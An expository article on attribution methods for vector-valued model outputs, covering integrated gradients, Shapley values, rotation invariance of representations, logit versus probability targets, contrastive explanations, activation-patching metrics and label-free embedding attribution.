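# Attribution for vector outputs: explaining embeddings, hidden states and multi-output heads

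## Why attribution needs a single number, and what a vector output changes

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a score. The parts are usually pixels for an image classifier and tokens, the words and word fragments into which the model splits text, for a language model. The score is positive if the part pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Almost all of these techniques assume that the output is one number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), defines an attribution for a model that returns a single real value, and for a classifier with many classes it uses the score of one class. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, also requires users whose models have several outputs to select one scalar value per example, according to its *FAQ*.

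Many outputs worth explaining are vectors, or lists of numbers. A phone's photo search turns each picture into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and finds similar pictures by looking for nearby embeddings. When a language model processes "they moored the boat at the bank", its hidden state for "bank" is a vector at an intermediate layer, where "boat" has already shifted the word's meaning from money towards water. A multi-output head is the last stage of a model that makes several predictions at once. For example, *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts age, a metabolic risk score and sex from 75 blood and clinical measurements.

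Embeddings and hidden states are both representations, meaning vectors that a model computes for an input. The explained input is the picture or sentence whose representation the analyst wants to explain. Tracing a representation back to the input differs from tracing the final output back to the model's internal parts. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* calls the first task "neuron attribution", which measures how much each input feature contributed to one hidden neuron, and the second "layer attribution", which measures how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the final output. Explaining a whole hidden state means doing neuron attribution for all of its coordinates. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) is an early example. It takes the gradient of a hidden state with respect to each input token and converts the results into shares between 0 and 1, to track how information from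 different tokens mixes from layer to layer. A token can have a large share in a hidden state that later layers ignore, so neither kind of attribution can replace the other.

### The attribution methods and their properties

Let $f(x)$ be a single number computed from an input with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the rate at which the output changes with it, $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product is exactly the feature's term in the sum. The method fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

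Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an uninformative input such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so $x$ receives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in $f$. In general, the scores from integrated gradients sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral well enough.

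Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature one half. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives everything to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ changes. Neither answer is wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

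Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games and treat features as players who join one after another. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, over all orders of joining:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r} \Big(v(B_r^{+}) - v(B_r)\Big)$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $r$. $B_r$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $B_r^{+}$ is the same set with $i$ added. The value $v$ of a set is the output when only the features in it are present and the rest are replaced with baseline values or averaged over data. Shapley values are complete too, but they can split the total differently from integrated gradients. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values assign half to each feature. Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^n$ evaluations,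 which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so practical tools such as SHAP approximate them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output's value as the initial "relevance" and works backwards through the network. Under the basic rule, each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied: $R_i = \sum_j (z_{ij}/\sum_k z_{kj})\,R_j$, where $z_{ij}$ is the input $x_i$ times the weight from $i$ to $j$. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Because the rule works on the network's layers rather than the function they compute, two networks with identical behaviour can receive different LRP scores, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out.

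Masking methods need no gradients. Occlusion replaces a patch of the input with a baseline value and records how far the output drops. RISE hides many random subsets of pixels and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. Both methods can produce masked images unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on such images may be arbitrary.

Linearity also matters a great deal for vectors. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two outputs, $a f_1 + b f_2$, are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each output. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values, occlusion and RISE are all linear. Methods that take the absolute value of a gradient are not. LRP's backward pass is linear in the relevance that enters it, so under the basic rule LRP is also linear for weighted sums of a network's outputs.

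Researchers often check attribution scores with deletion and insertion tests. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe these tests for images in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*. A deletion test starts from the intact image and replaces its pixels with those of a blurred copy, highest-scoring pixels first, while tracking some measure of the output, usually the probability of a class. If the scores are good, the measure drops early and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test restores the original pixels in the same order, and good scores give a large area. When the output is a vector, researchers also have to choose which measure to track. Lin and colleagues used two: a similarity score between representations, and the class probability from a classifier that takes the representation as input.

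### The attribution matrix

When the model returns $m$ numbers, $f(x) = (f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x))$, any of these methods can run once per output dimension. The results form the attribution matrix $A$, with one row per input feature and one column per output dimension. The entry $A_{ij}$ is what feature $i$ contributed to dimension $j$, and row $i$ is that feature's contribution vector. If the method is complete, column $j$ sums to $f_j(x) - f_j(x')$, so the contribution vectors add up to the representation minus its value at the baseline.

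The gradient version of this table is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial f_j/\partial x_i$. Multiplying each row by $x_i$ gives gradient times input for every output dimension at once. A token enters a language model as a vector, so it occupies several rows, which must be merged to give a result per token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual ways to do this for a single output: taking a norm of the token's gradient, or taking the dot product of that gradient with the token's embedding. The dot product extends directly to vector outputs, since applying it to each column gives one contribution vector per token.

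An example shows what the matrix does not determine. Suppose we have a three-token sentence and a two-dimensional representation that is $(0, 0)$ at the baseline.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 4 | 1 |
| Token B | −4 | 1 |
| Token C | 0 | 1 |
| Sum (the representation) | 0 | 3 |

The table contains every token's contribution, but we still can't tell from it which token mattered most, because vectors, unlike numbers, have no natural order. A and B each moved the representation a long way along dimension 1, but in opposite directions, so those movements cancel in the total. C moved it only a short way, but entirely in the direction of the total change.

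Biccari and colleagues proved that a Shapley method cannot avoid the table by treating all the dimensions jointly unless it gives up at least one of the classical axioms. Carried over unchanged to vector outputs, these axioms require that the contributions sum to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature without effect gets nothing, and attributions add when games add. Only the ordinary Shapley formula, applied to each dimension separately, satisfies all four. To see why, suppose that a group of $k$ features produces a vector $c$ when all of them are present and nothing otherwise. Features outside the group get zero, and the members get equal shares that sum to $c$, so each member gets $c/k$ and no credit can move between dimensions. All other games are weighted sums of games like this one, so additivity determines their attributions too. The result depends on the axioms,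 and Biccari and colleagues accept that weaker ones would permit rules that mix outputs. It also doesn't provide a way to rank the contribution vectors.

When the output has few dimensions, an analyst can look at every column of the attribution matrix. *MEDALLION* (2026), a method for explaining low-dimensional maps of complex data, computes one set of feature scores per map coordinate, and a map for display has only two coordinates. Inspecting every column does not scale to language models, where a hidden state with 1,280 dimensions, a modest size, gives 25,600 attribution scores for a sentence of 20 tokens.

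### Two routes to one score per feature

An analyst can get one score per input feature by reducing either the output vector before attribution or the attribution matrix after it. In the first approach, a function $g$ turns the vector into a number by picking a dimension, projecting onto a direction or measuring similarity to another vector, and the method attributes $g(f(x))$ like any other scalar. In the second, the method attributes every dimension, and the analyst then collapses each row of the matrix with a sum, a weighted sum or a norm.

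For linear methods the routes coincide whenever the aggregation is a weighted sum. Write $a_i(f_j)$ for the score that feature $i$ receives for dimension $j$, and let $w$ be a fixed vector of weights. Linearity gives

$$\sum_j w_j A_{ij} = \sum_j w_j\, a_i(f_j) = a_i\Big(\sum_j w_j f_j\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the attribution of one number, the projection of the representation onto the direction $w$. Projecting first takes much less computation because the method runs once instead of $m$ times. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses this identity to avoid computing the full matrix. The weights must stay constant while the method varies the input; otherwise the target is no longer a projection onto a fixed direction.

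Reducing the output to a scalar before attribution and combining the columns of the attribution matrix afterwards can give different results when the reduction is nonlinear. Taking the norm of each feature's row is not equivalent to attributing a weighted sum of the outputs with fixed weights $w$, because each row would need a different $w$. If the scalar target $g$ is nonlinear, the result depends on the attribution method. Gradient times input still gives a weighted sum of the columns, by the chain rule, with weights $\partial g/\partial f_j$ evaluated at the explained input. Under integrated gradients, those weights change along the path from the baseline, so in general no reweighting of the finished matrix reproduces the result.

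Users can also get a projection they never chose. In Captum's functions for hidden neurons, selecting a range of neurons returns the attribution of their sum, not one attribution per neuron (see Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation), which is a projection onto $w = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Choosing the target deliberately can improve attributions. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and Arora (2026) built gradient-based attributions for language models with several targets, including the score of one candidate word, the whole predicted distribution and the model's uncertainty. In token-removal tests across six models and two datasets, the versions that targeted the distribution and the uncertainty beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

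### Why a single coordinate usually means nothing

The simplest scalar target is one coordinate, and it works well when the coordinates have names. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe an idealised prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. Each probability is worth explaining, and so is the effect of treatment, which is the difference between them and a projection onto $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. The coordinates of a representation have no such names, and in many models they are also arbitrary.

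Suppose the next layer multiplies the representation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without changing lengths or angles and satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. If we change the model to produce $Qh$ instead of $h$ and replace $W$ with $WQ^\top$, the next layer computes $WQ^\top Qh = Wh$, as before. The two models give the same output for every input, but the coordinates of their representations differ. In the three-token example, a quarter turn that sends $(a, b)$ to $(b, -a)$ gives the contribution vectors $(1, -4)$, $(1, 4)$ and $(1, 0)$. An analyst explaining "dimension 1" would report 4, −4 and 0 for the original model and 1, 1 and 1 for the changed one.

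The argument extends to entire transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer takes its input from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that rotating the stream throughout the network and folding the rotation into the weights gives an equivalent model. The proof requires the normalisation between layers to be RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so the two operations can be applied in either order. The paper used this result to compress models by rotating the signal onto its directions of greatest variation and deleting the least important ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks without further training. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer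 Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested the invariance directly by multiplying a trained model's weights by random rotations. The test loss, initially about 3.02, changed by less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

Rotating a representation by $Q$ changes the coordinates of its contribution vectors, but under a linear method the vectors rotate with it, so their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. A projection score also stays the same if the direction $w$ rotates too, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$. A direction that comes from the model itself, such as the direction towards another input's representation, rotates this way, but "coordinate 17" does not. If only a purely linear layer uses the representation, $Q$ can be replaced by any invertible matrix, and then lengths change as well.

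Nonlinear functions that act on each coordinate separately remove the freedom to rotate the axes. ReLU, for example, sets negative values to zero, so its effect depends on where the axes lie. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proved that in two or more dimensions, a fixed function applied entry by entry commutes with every rotation only if it is linear. The residual stream can still be rotated, because the weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity and restore it afterwards, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The choice of axes is much narrower between those two weight matrices, and the proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which rotates the stream freely, only reorders the neurons there. Image embeddings that come directly from a ReLU, as in the ResNet models that Lin and colleagues tested, also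 have preferred axes because of the nonlinearity.

Normalisation can interfere too. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. This exception is mild, since Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which converts a LayerNorm model to an RMSNorm one with the same output.

Training can also make some coordinates stand out. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 with extreme values, which would be very unlikely if features lay in random directions. Changing the normalisation did not remove them, and further experiments gave evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus, in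 *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on a model with 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis, which is high when a few coordinates are very large, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with plain gradient descent and momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. An analyst who chooses to explain one of these large coordinates still needs separate evidence of what it represents, because its size does not show this.

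## Choosing the target when outputs have names: classes, tokens, boxes and pixels

The outputs of a classifier or a language model have names, unlike the coordinates of a hidden state. One number might stand for the class "zebra" and another for the word "barking". The analyst still has to choose a scalar target, because several numbers can express the same prediction but lead to different attributions.

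A classifier first computes a score for each class $c$, the logit $z_c$, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A language model does the same when it predicts the next token, with its whole vocabulary as the classes. Analysts commonly explain the logit $z_c$, the probability $p_c$, or the logit difference $z_c - z_k$, which compares $c$ with one named alternative $k$. They can also explain a divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution moves when the input changes. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/p'_k)$, where $P$ is the distribution for the original input and $P'$ is the one for the changed input.

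*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from" as an example. Our invented model can continue it with only three words, "barking", "crying" and "walking", and each logit is a sum of contributions from the input words. "From" adds 2 to all three logits, "dog" adds 2 to "barking" and "walking", and "stop" adds 2 to "barking" and "crying". The table shows how far each target falls when we remove one word or, for the divergence, how far the distribution moves.

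| Word removed | Logit of "barking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" | Probability of "barking" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| stop | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The logit gives the three words equal importance, although "from" has no influence on the choice. The probability and the divergence both give "from" zero, but they do not distinguish "dog" from "stop". Only the logit differences show that "dog" counts against "crying" and "stop" counts against "walking".

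### A single logit has no fixed zero point

The zero for "from" follows from a general property of softmax. Adding the same amount $g$ to every logit multiplies each exponential by $e^g$, which cancels between numerator and denominator, so no probability changes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to all logits changes every logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$ but leaves the predictions the same. Someone could therefore give a classifier almost any logit heatmap without changing its behaviour.

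*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modified VGG19, an image classifier, by adding to every logit a quantity that depends on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. It then tested Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late convolutional layer. The heatmaps for logits became strongly distorted, while those for probabilities stayed the same.

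A weighted sum of logits $\sum_k w_k z_k$ is unaffected by such shifts exactly when its weights sum to zero. The weights in a difference of two logits do, but those in a difference between two groups of logits may not. Suppose we test whether a model prefers singular verbs by adding up the logits of 30 singular verbs and subtracting those of 20 plural ones. An input word that adds 2 to every logit then scores 20. Comparing the groups' averages instead fixes this. This argument applies only to softmax outputs. In a multi-output head that predicts several independent labels by passing each logit through its own sigmoid, a common shift changes every prediction, so a single logit is a sound target.

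Ordinary logit heatmaps usually look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret offered an explanation based on reading $z_c$ as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, which is high for inputs that look typical of class $c$. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, gradients became more structured and explanatory when training brought this density closer to that of the real data, and less so when training did the opposite. On this reading, a logit heatmap for "zebra" shows what makes the picture typical of zebras, which may not be what made the model choose "zebra" over "horse". The same problem affects deletion tests that track a logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommended tracking the probability or the accuracy instead.

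### A probability is already a contrast

Differentiating the softmax gives $\partial p_c/\partial z_k = p_c(\mathbb{1}[k=c] - p_k)$, where the indicator is 1 if $k = c$ and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Big)$$

The bracket subtracts the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients, so anything common to all of them disappears. Moving class $c$ out of the sum gives an equivalent form:

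$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{k\neq c} \frac{p_k}{1-p_c} \nabla z_k\Big)$$

The attribution now compares the class with a weighted average of the other classes, in which the most likely of them has the largest weight. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching identity for Grad-CAM, whose heatmap for a class probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps.

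Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast as an explanation method in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. On nine image classifiers, they changed pixels slightly in the directions given by each explanation. Following the plain logit gradient raised the target class's logit, while following the weighted contrast raised its probability and the classifier's accuracy. Contrasting the target with only the highest-scoring other class had a similar effect. Subtracting an average over all the other classes, most of them irrelevant to the picture, worked no better than the plain gradient.

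They also tested Grad-CAM on bird photographs for which the model's second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, this species had 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. When they blurred everything except the regions marked as favouring it, its share rose to 0.461 with logit heatmaps and to 0.759 with probability heatmaps. Keeping only the regions marked as counting against it should have lowered its share. The share fell to 0.199 with probability heatmaps but rose to 0.402 with logit heatmaps, so the logit heatmaps did not reliably identify evidence against the species.

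The drawback of explaining the probability is that its gradient contains the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$. This factor equals 0.25 when $p_c = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 when $p_c = 0.99$, so the same evidence produces a gradient about 25 times smaller when the model is confident. Within a single input, the factor scales every feature's score equally and does not change their ranking. But it distorts comparisons between inputs, and an average over a dataset will mostly reflect the examples where $p_c$ is far from both 0 and 1. Explaining the log-odds, $\log\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$, keeps the weighted contrast and removes the factor.

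Integrated gradients is less affected by this fading because it also collects gradients along the path, where the model is less certain. This may partly explain why the better target differs between methods. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM-family heatmap methods did better on probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, and plain gradient methods varied.

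### A divergence has no slope at the input and no direction

A divergence doesn't require the analyst to name an output, and it picks up changes anywhere in the distribution. But $D(P\,\|\,P')$ is never negative and is zero when the input is unchanged, so the unperturbed input is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Written out, the gradient at that point is $-\sum_k p_k \nabla \log p_k = -\sum_k \nabla p_k$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Gradient times input would therefore give every feature a score of 0.

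Using a divergence therefore requires either an actual change to the input, such as erasing a word, or a path from a baseline. For a small change $\delta$, the divergence is roughly $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution. Doubling the change therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, and the effects of two features do not simply add up.

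The divergence also doesn't show whether a word made an answer more or less likely. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, removing one word might raise the first answer to 0.7 and removing another might lower it to 0.3, but both removals produce a divergence of 0.087. An auditor who wants to know whether a word helped or hurt a particular answer needs another target.

### Contrastive explanation, from zebras to benchmark failures

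*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gave an early example of the problem of shared evidence. On a picture of a zebra and an African elephant, LRP produced the same heatmap for both classes. A contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra when the target class was "zebra".

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked out the geometry for text classifiers. The last layer computes each logit as a dot product $w_c \cdot h$ between a weight vector and the final representation $h$. The difference between the predicted class and an alternative, which they called the fact and the foil, is then $u \cdot h$ with $u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$. Any direction $v$ at right angles to $u$ satisfies $v \cdot w_{\text{fact}} = v \cdot w_{\text{foil}}$ and supports both classes equally.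 Projecting $h$ onto $u$,

$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h,$$

discards everything that the two classes share and preserves their logit difference. In this way the names of two outputs supply a projection direction. Representations without named outputs need another source for it, such as sets of corpus and foil examples.

Jacovi and colleagues measured an input feature's effect by removing it and recording the change in $p_{\text{fact}}/(p_{\text{fact}}+p_{\text{foil}})$, which depends only on the logit difference. In a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies, erasing linear information about gender from the representation changed this ratio by 0.804 for "paralegal" against "attorney" and by 0.225 for the next most affected pair, "professor" against "teacher". In the dataset, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men, so the model had apparently used gender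 to separate two jobs with similar descriptions. An explanation of "paralegal" alone would not have shown an auditor which decision depended on gender.

Yin and Neubig extended the idea to language models, whose vocabularies contain tens of thousands of alternatives. They replaced the model's output for the predicted word with the difference between its outputs for that word and for a foil. They tried this with the gradient's norm, gradient times input, and erasure of single words. The last two methods are linear in the model's output, so their contrastive score is the predicted word's score minus the foil's.

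Their first test used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The evidence for the right pronoun is "teenagers", so a good explanation should rank that word first. They scored each method by the average of 1/rank for the evidence, which is 1 if the evidence always comes first. On pronoun gender in GPT-2, contrast raised this score from 0.764 to 0.964 for erasure and from 0.468 to 0.791 for gradient times input. Random attributions scored 0.718.

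Contrast did not always help. For agreement between determiner and noun, as in "this mouse" against "this mice", it lowered the score of gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.984 to 0.507. The determiner comes right before the noun in these sentences. Without contrast, the method usually ranks the last word highest, so it could score almost perfectly without detecting agreement. The gain from contrast was generally larger when the evidence was further back in the sentence. These tests compare explanations with what grammar requires, but a model may reach the right word by other means.

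In the second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, in 4,000 trials. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With gradient times input, accuracy was 64.0% for ordinary explanations and 65.6% for contrastive ones. With erasure, it was 63.1% and 64.6%. In Yin and Neubig's statistical model, contrast added 1.5 percentage points, a borderline significant effect (p = 0.050). Contrast changed participants' opinions more than their accuracy. They called 64.9% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 46.5% of the ordinary ones.

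In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later moved from prepared sentences to failures of small open models on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, agentic tasks, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would lead the model to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, so the model preferred the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1. Only 17% to 41% of the failures yielded such a pair.

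Where a pair existed, the contrast was often informative. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted strongly against that token, but it did so only in a model with 4 billion parameters. On three of the four benchmarks, a heatmap over the input alone revealed a pattern of this kind in most of the usable cases. The exception was mathematics, where many errors remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced contributions through the layers. A wrong digit in a calculation of $1.0175^{20}$, for instance, depends more on arithmetic inside the model than on any word of the prompt. The researchers made these judgments by reading the heatmaps themselves, though two of them checked each finding independently.

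### Answers of several tokens

A logit difference compares two tokens at one position, but many answers span several tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) follows a common convention and scores only the first token of a multi-token answer, such as a country's name. This fails when both answers start with the same token, as "United States" and "United Kingdom" may, because the difference is then zero whichever country the model would name.

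Another option is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer, $\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its scalar target. *DeltaTrace* (2026) takes a score for any chosen span of a stored response, measures how it changes when prompt tokens are masked, and divides that change into signed contributions that add up to it.

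An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each term compares one token with the whole vocabulary, not with a particular alternative. For single-token answers, subtracting two log-probabilities gives the logit difference, because the softmax denominators cancel. For longer answers, the denominators cancel only up to and including the first token where the answers differ. After that, the two answers have different contexts, so the comparison also includes how predictable each continuation is. An auditor comparing "approve" with a long, unusual refusal may therefore be explaining the refusal's wording.

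### The metric changes which components activation patching finds

The choice of target also matters when attributing an output to a model's internal components. Activation patching runs a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". It then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", the component matters. The measured size of this shift depends on the metric, which serves as the scalar target.

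Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In GPT-2 XL, they patched layers at each token of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and added up the effects. The last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would conclude much more firmly that the model recalls facts at the subject's last token.

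They also studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that lower the model's score for the right name. Patching detected both heads when the metric was the logit difference or the KL divergence, but missed one when it was probability. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 required for detection. With a stronger corruption, the right name's probability started at 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads.

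KL divergence could detect harmful heads here because Zhang and Nanda measured the distance from the clean run and checked whether patching reduced it. The sign of the effect then shows whether the output moved towards the clean distribution, not whether it favoured an answer. They recommended the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally, and considered KL divergence a reasonable alternative.

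Benchmarks have since adopted that recommendation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, evaluate methods for finding circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a task. Their measure of faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. They concede that no choice of $m$ is perfect and that the metric helps to define the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) kept the same $m$, and *Beyond Patching* calls the difference between clean and corrupted logit differences the canonical statistic for this kind of analysis.

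Researchers agree on $m$ but still disagree about what makes a circuit good. Mueller and colleagues use two scores. The area under $f$ across circuit sizes rewards components that help the model, while the area between $f$ and 1 rewards circuits that match the full model, including its harmful components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the second score can penalize a method for finding harmful components, since including them lowers $f$.

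Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used a difference of probabilities and reported numerical problems with KL divergence. They also found that some alarming faithfulness scores arose because the score is a ratio. On inputs where the full model barely changes its output, the denominator is small, which makes a modest error look very large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a good average score can also hide failures on single inputs.

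The metric is only one source of disagreement between studies. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two other settings, how to average over examples and which kind of patch to use, on one task. The new circuit's overlap with the reference circuit was 0.086, on a scale where 1 means identical. Wu and colleagues found groups of differently worded prompts for the same grammatical task whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost nothing in common. A difference between two studies' circuits can be attributed to the target only if both used the same prompts, patches and averaging.

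### Boxes and pixels

Object detectors and segmentation models produce many named outputs at once. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with class scores and coordinates. A segmentation model returns a set of class logits for every pixel. Explaining each pixel separately would give as many heatmaps as the image has pixels, so the natural shortcut is to pool the logits for one class over a region $M$, for example as $\sum_{u \in M} z_c(u)$, where $z_c(u)$ is the logit for class $c$ at pixel $u$.

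Under a linear method, opposite effects on different pixels cancel in this sum. Suppose a strip of road raises the "car" logit by 3 at 100 pixels of the region and lowers it by 3 at 100 others. The strip's pooled score is zero, although it changed the outline of the predicted car. Interior pixels usually outnumber those at the edge, so the sum also explains little about why the boundary lies where it does. To explain the boundary, it is better to pool the difference between the "car" and "road" logits over a narrow band along it. The region $M$ must stay fixed while the method alters the image. If $M$ follows the model's current prediction, the sum can fall merely because the region shrank.

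Detectors add a matching problem. They discard overlapping boxes before returning a result, so a partly masked image may produce a different list, and the analyst has to decide which new box corresponds to the old one. One solution is to multiply the overlap between the boxes by the class probability and explain the product. The product falls both when the box moves and when the class becomes less certain, so the heatmap cannot show which happened. Separate heatmaps for the class score and each coordinate can show this, but they require running the method five times per box.

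## Explaining an embedding by its similarity to itself

An embedding has no named outputs to contrast, so analysts need a scalar target that works without labels. They usually look for the features whose removal would most change the representation. They compute the representation $f(x)$ of the input being explained once, hold it fixed, and measure its similarity to the representation $f(\tilde x)$ of an altered input $\tilde x$. The two common similarity measures, the dot product and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, can rank the same features very differently.

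### Label-free feature importance

Crabbé and van der Schaar arrived at the dot product by way of classifiers. An explanation of a classifier normally covers one class and ignores the rest, even when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. They suggested attributing every class and weighting the results by the class probabilities:

$$b_i = \sum_j f_j(x)\, a_i(f_j)$$

If one class has a probability near 1, this is the ordinary explanation of that class. For a linear method, this weighted sum is again the attribution of a single scalar target, $g_x$:

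$$b_i = a_i\Big(\sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j\Big) = a_i(g_x), \qquad g_x(\tilde x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, f_j(\tilde x) = f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)$$

They then used the same target for representations, whose coordinates are not probabilities. They argued that a coordinate is usually a neuron's activation, so an inactive neuron has the value 0 and gets no weight, while a strongly active one gets a large weight. This reasoning suits a representation that comes out of a ReLU, but suits their own MNIST encoder less well. That encoder's last layer is linear, so its coordinates can be negative and 0 doesn't mean "inactive".

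The projection direction is the representation $f(x)$ itself, so a feature's score is the dot product of its contribution vector with $f(x)$. In the earlier three-token example, the contribution vectors were $(4, 1)$, $(-4, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the representation was $(0, 3)$, so all three tokens score 3.
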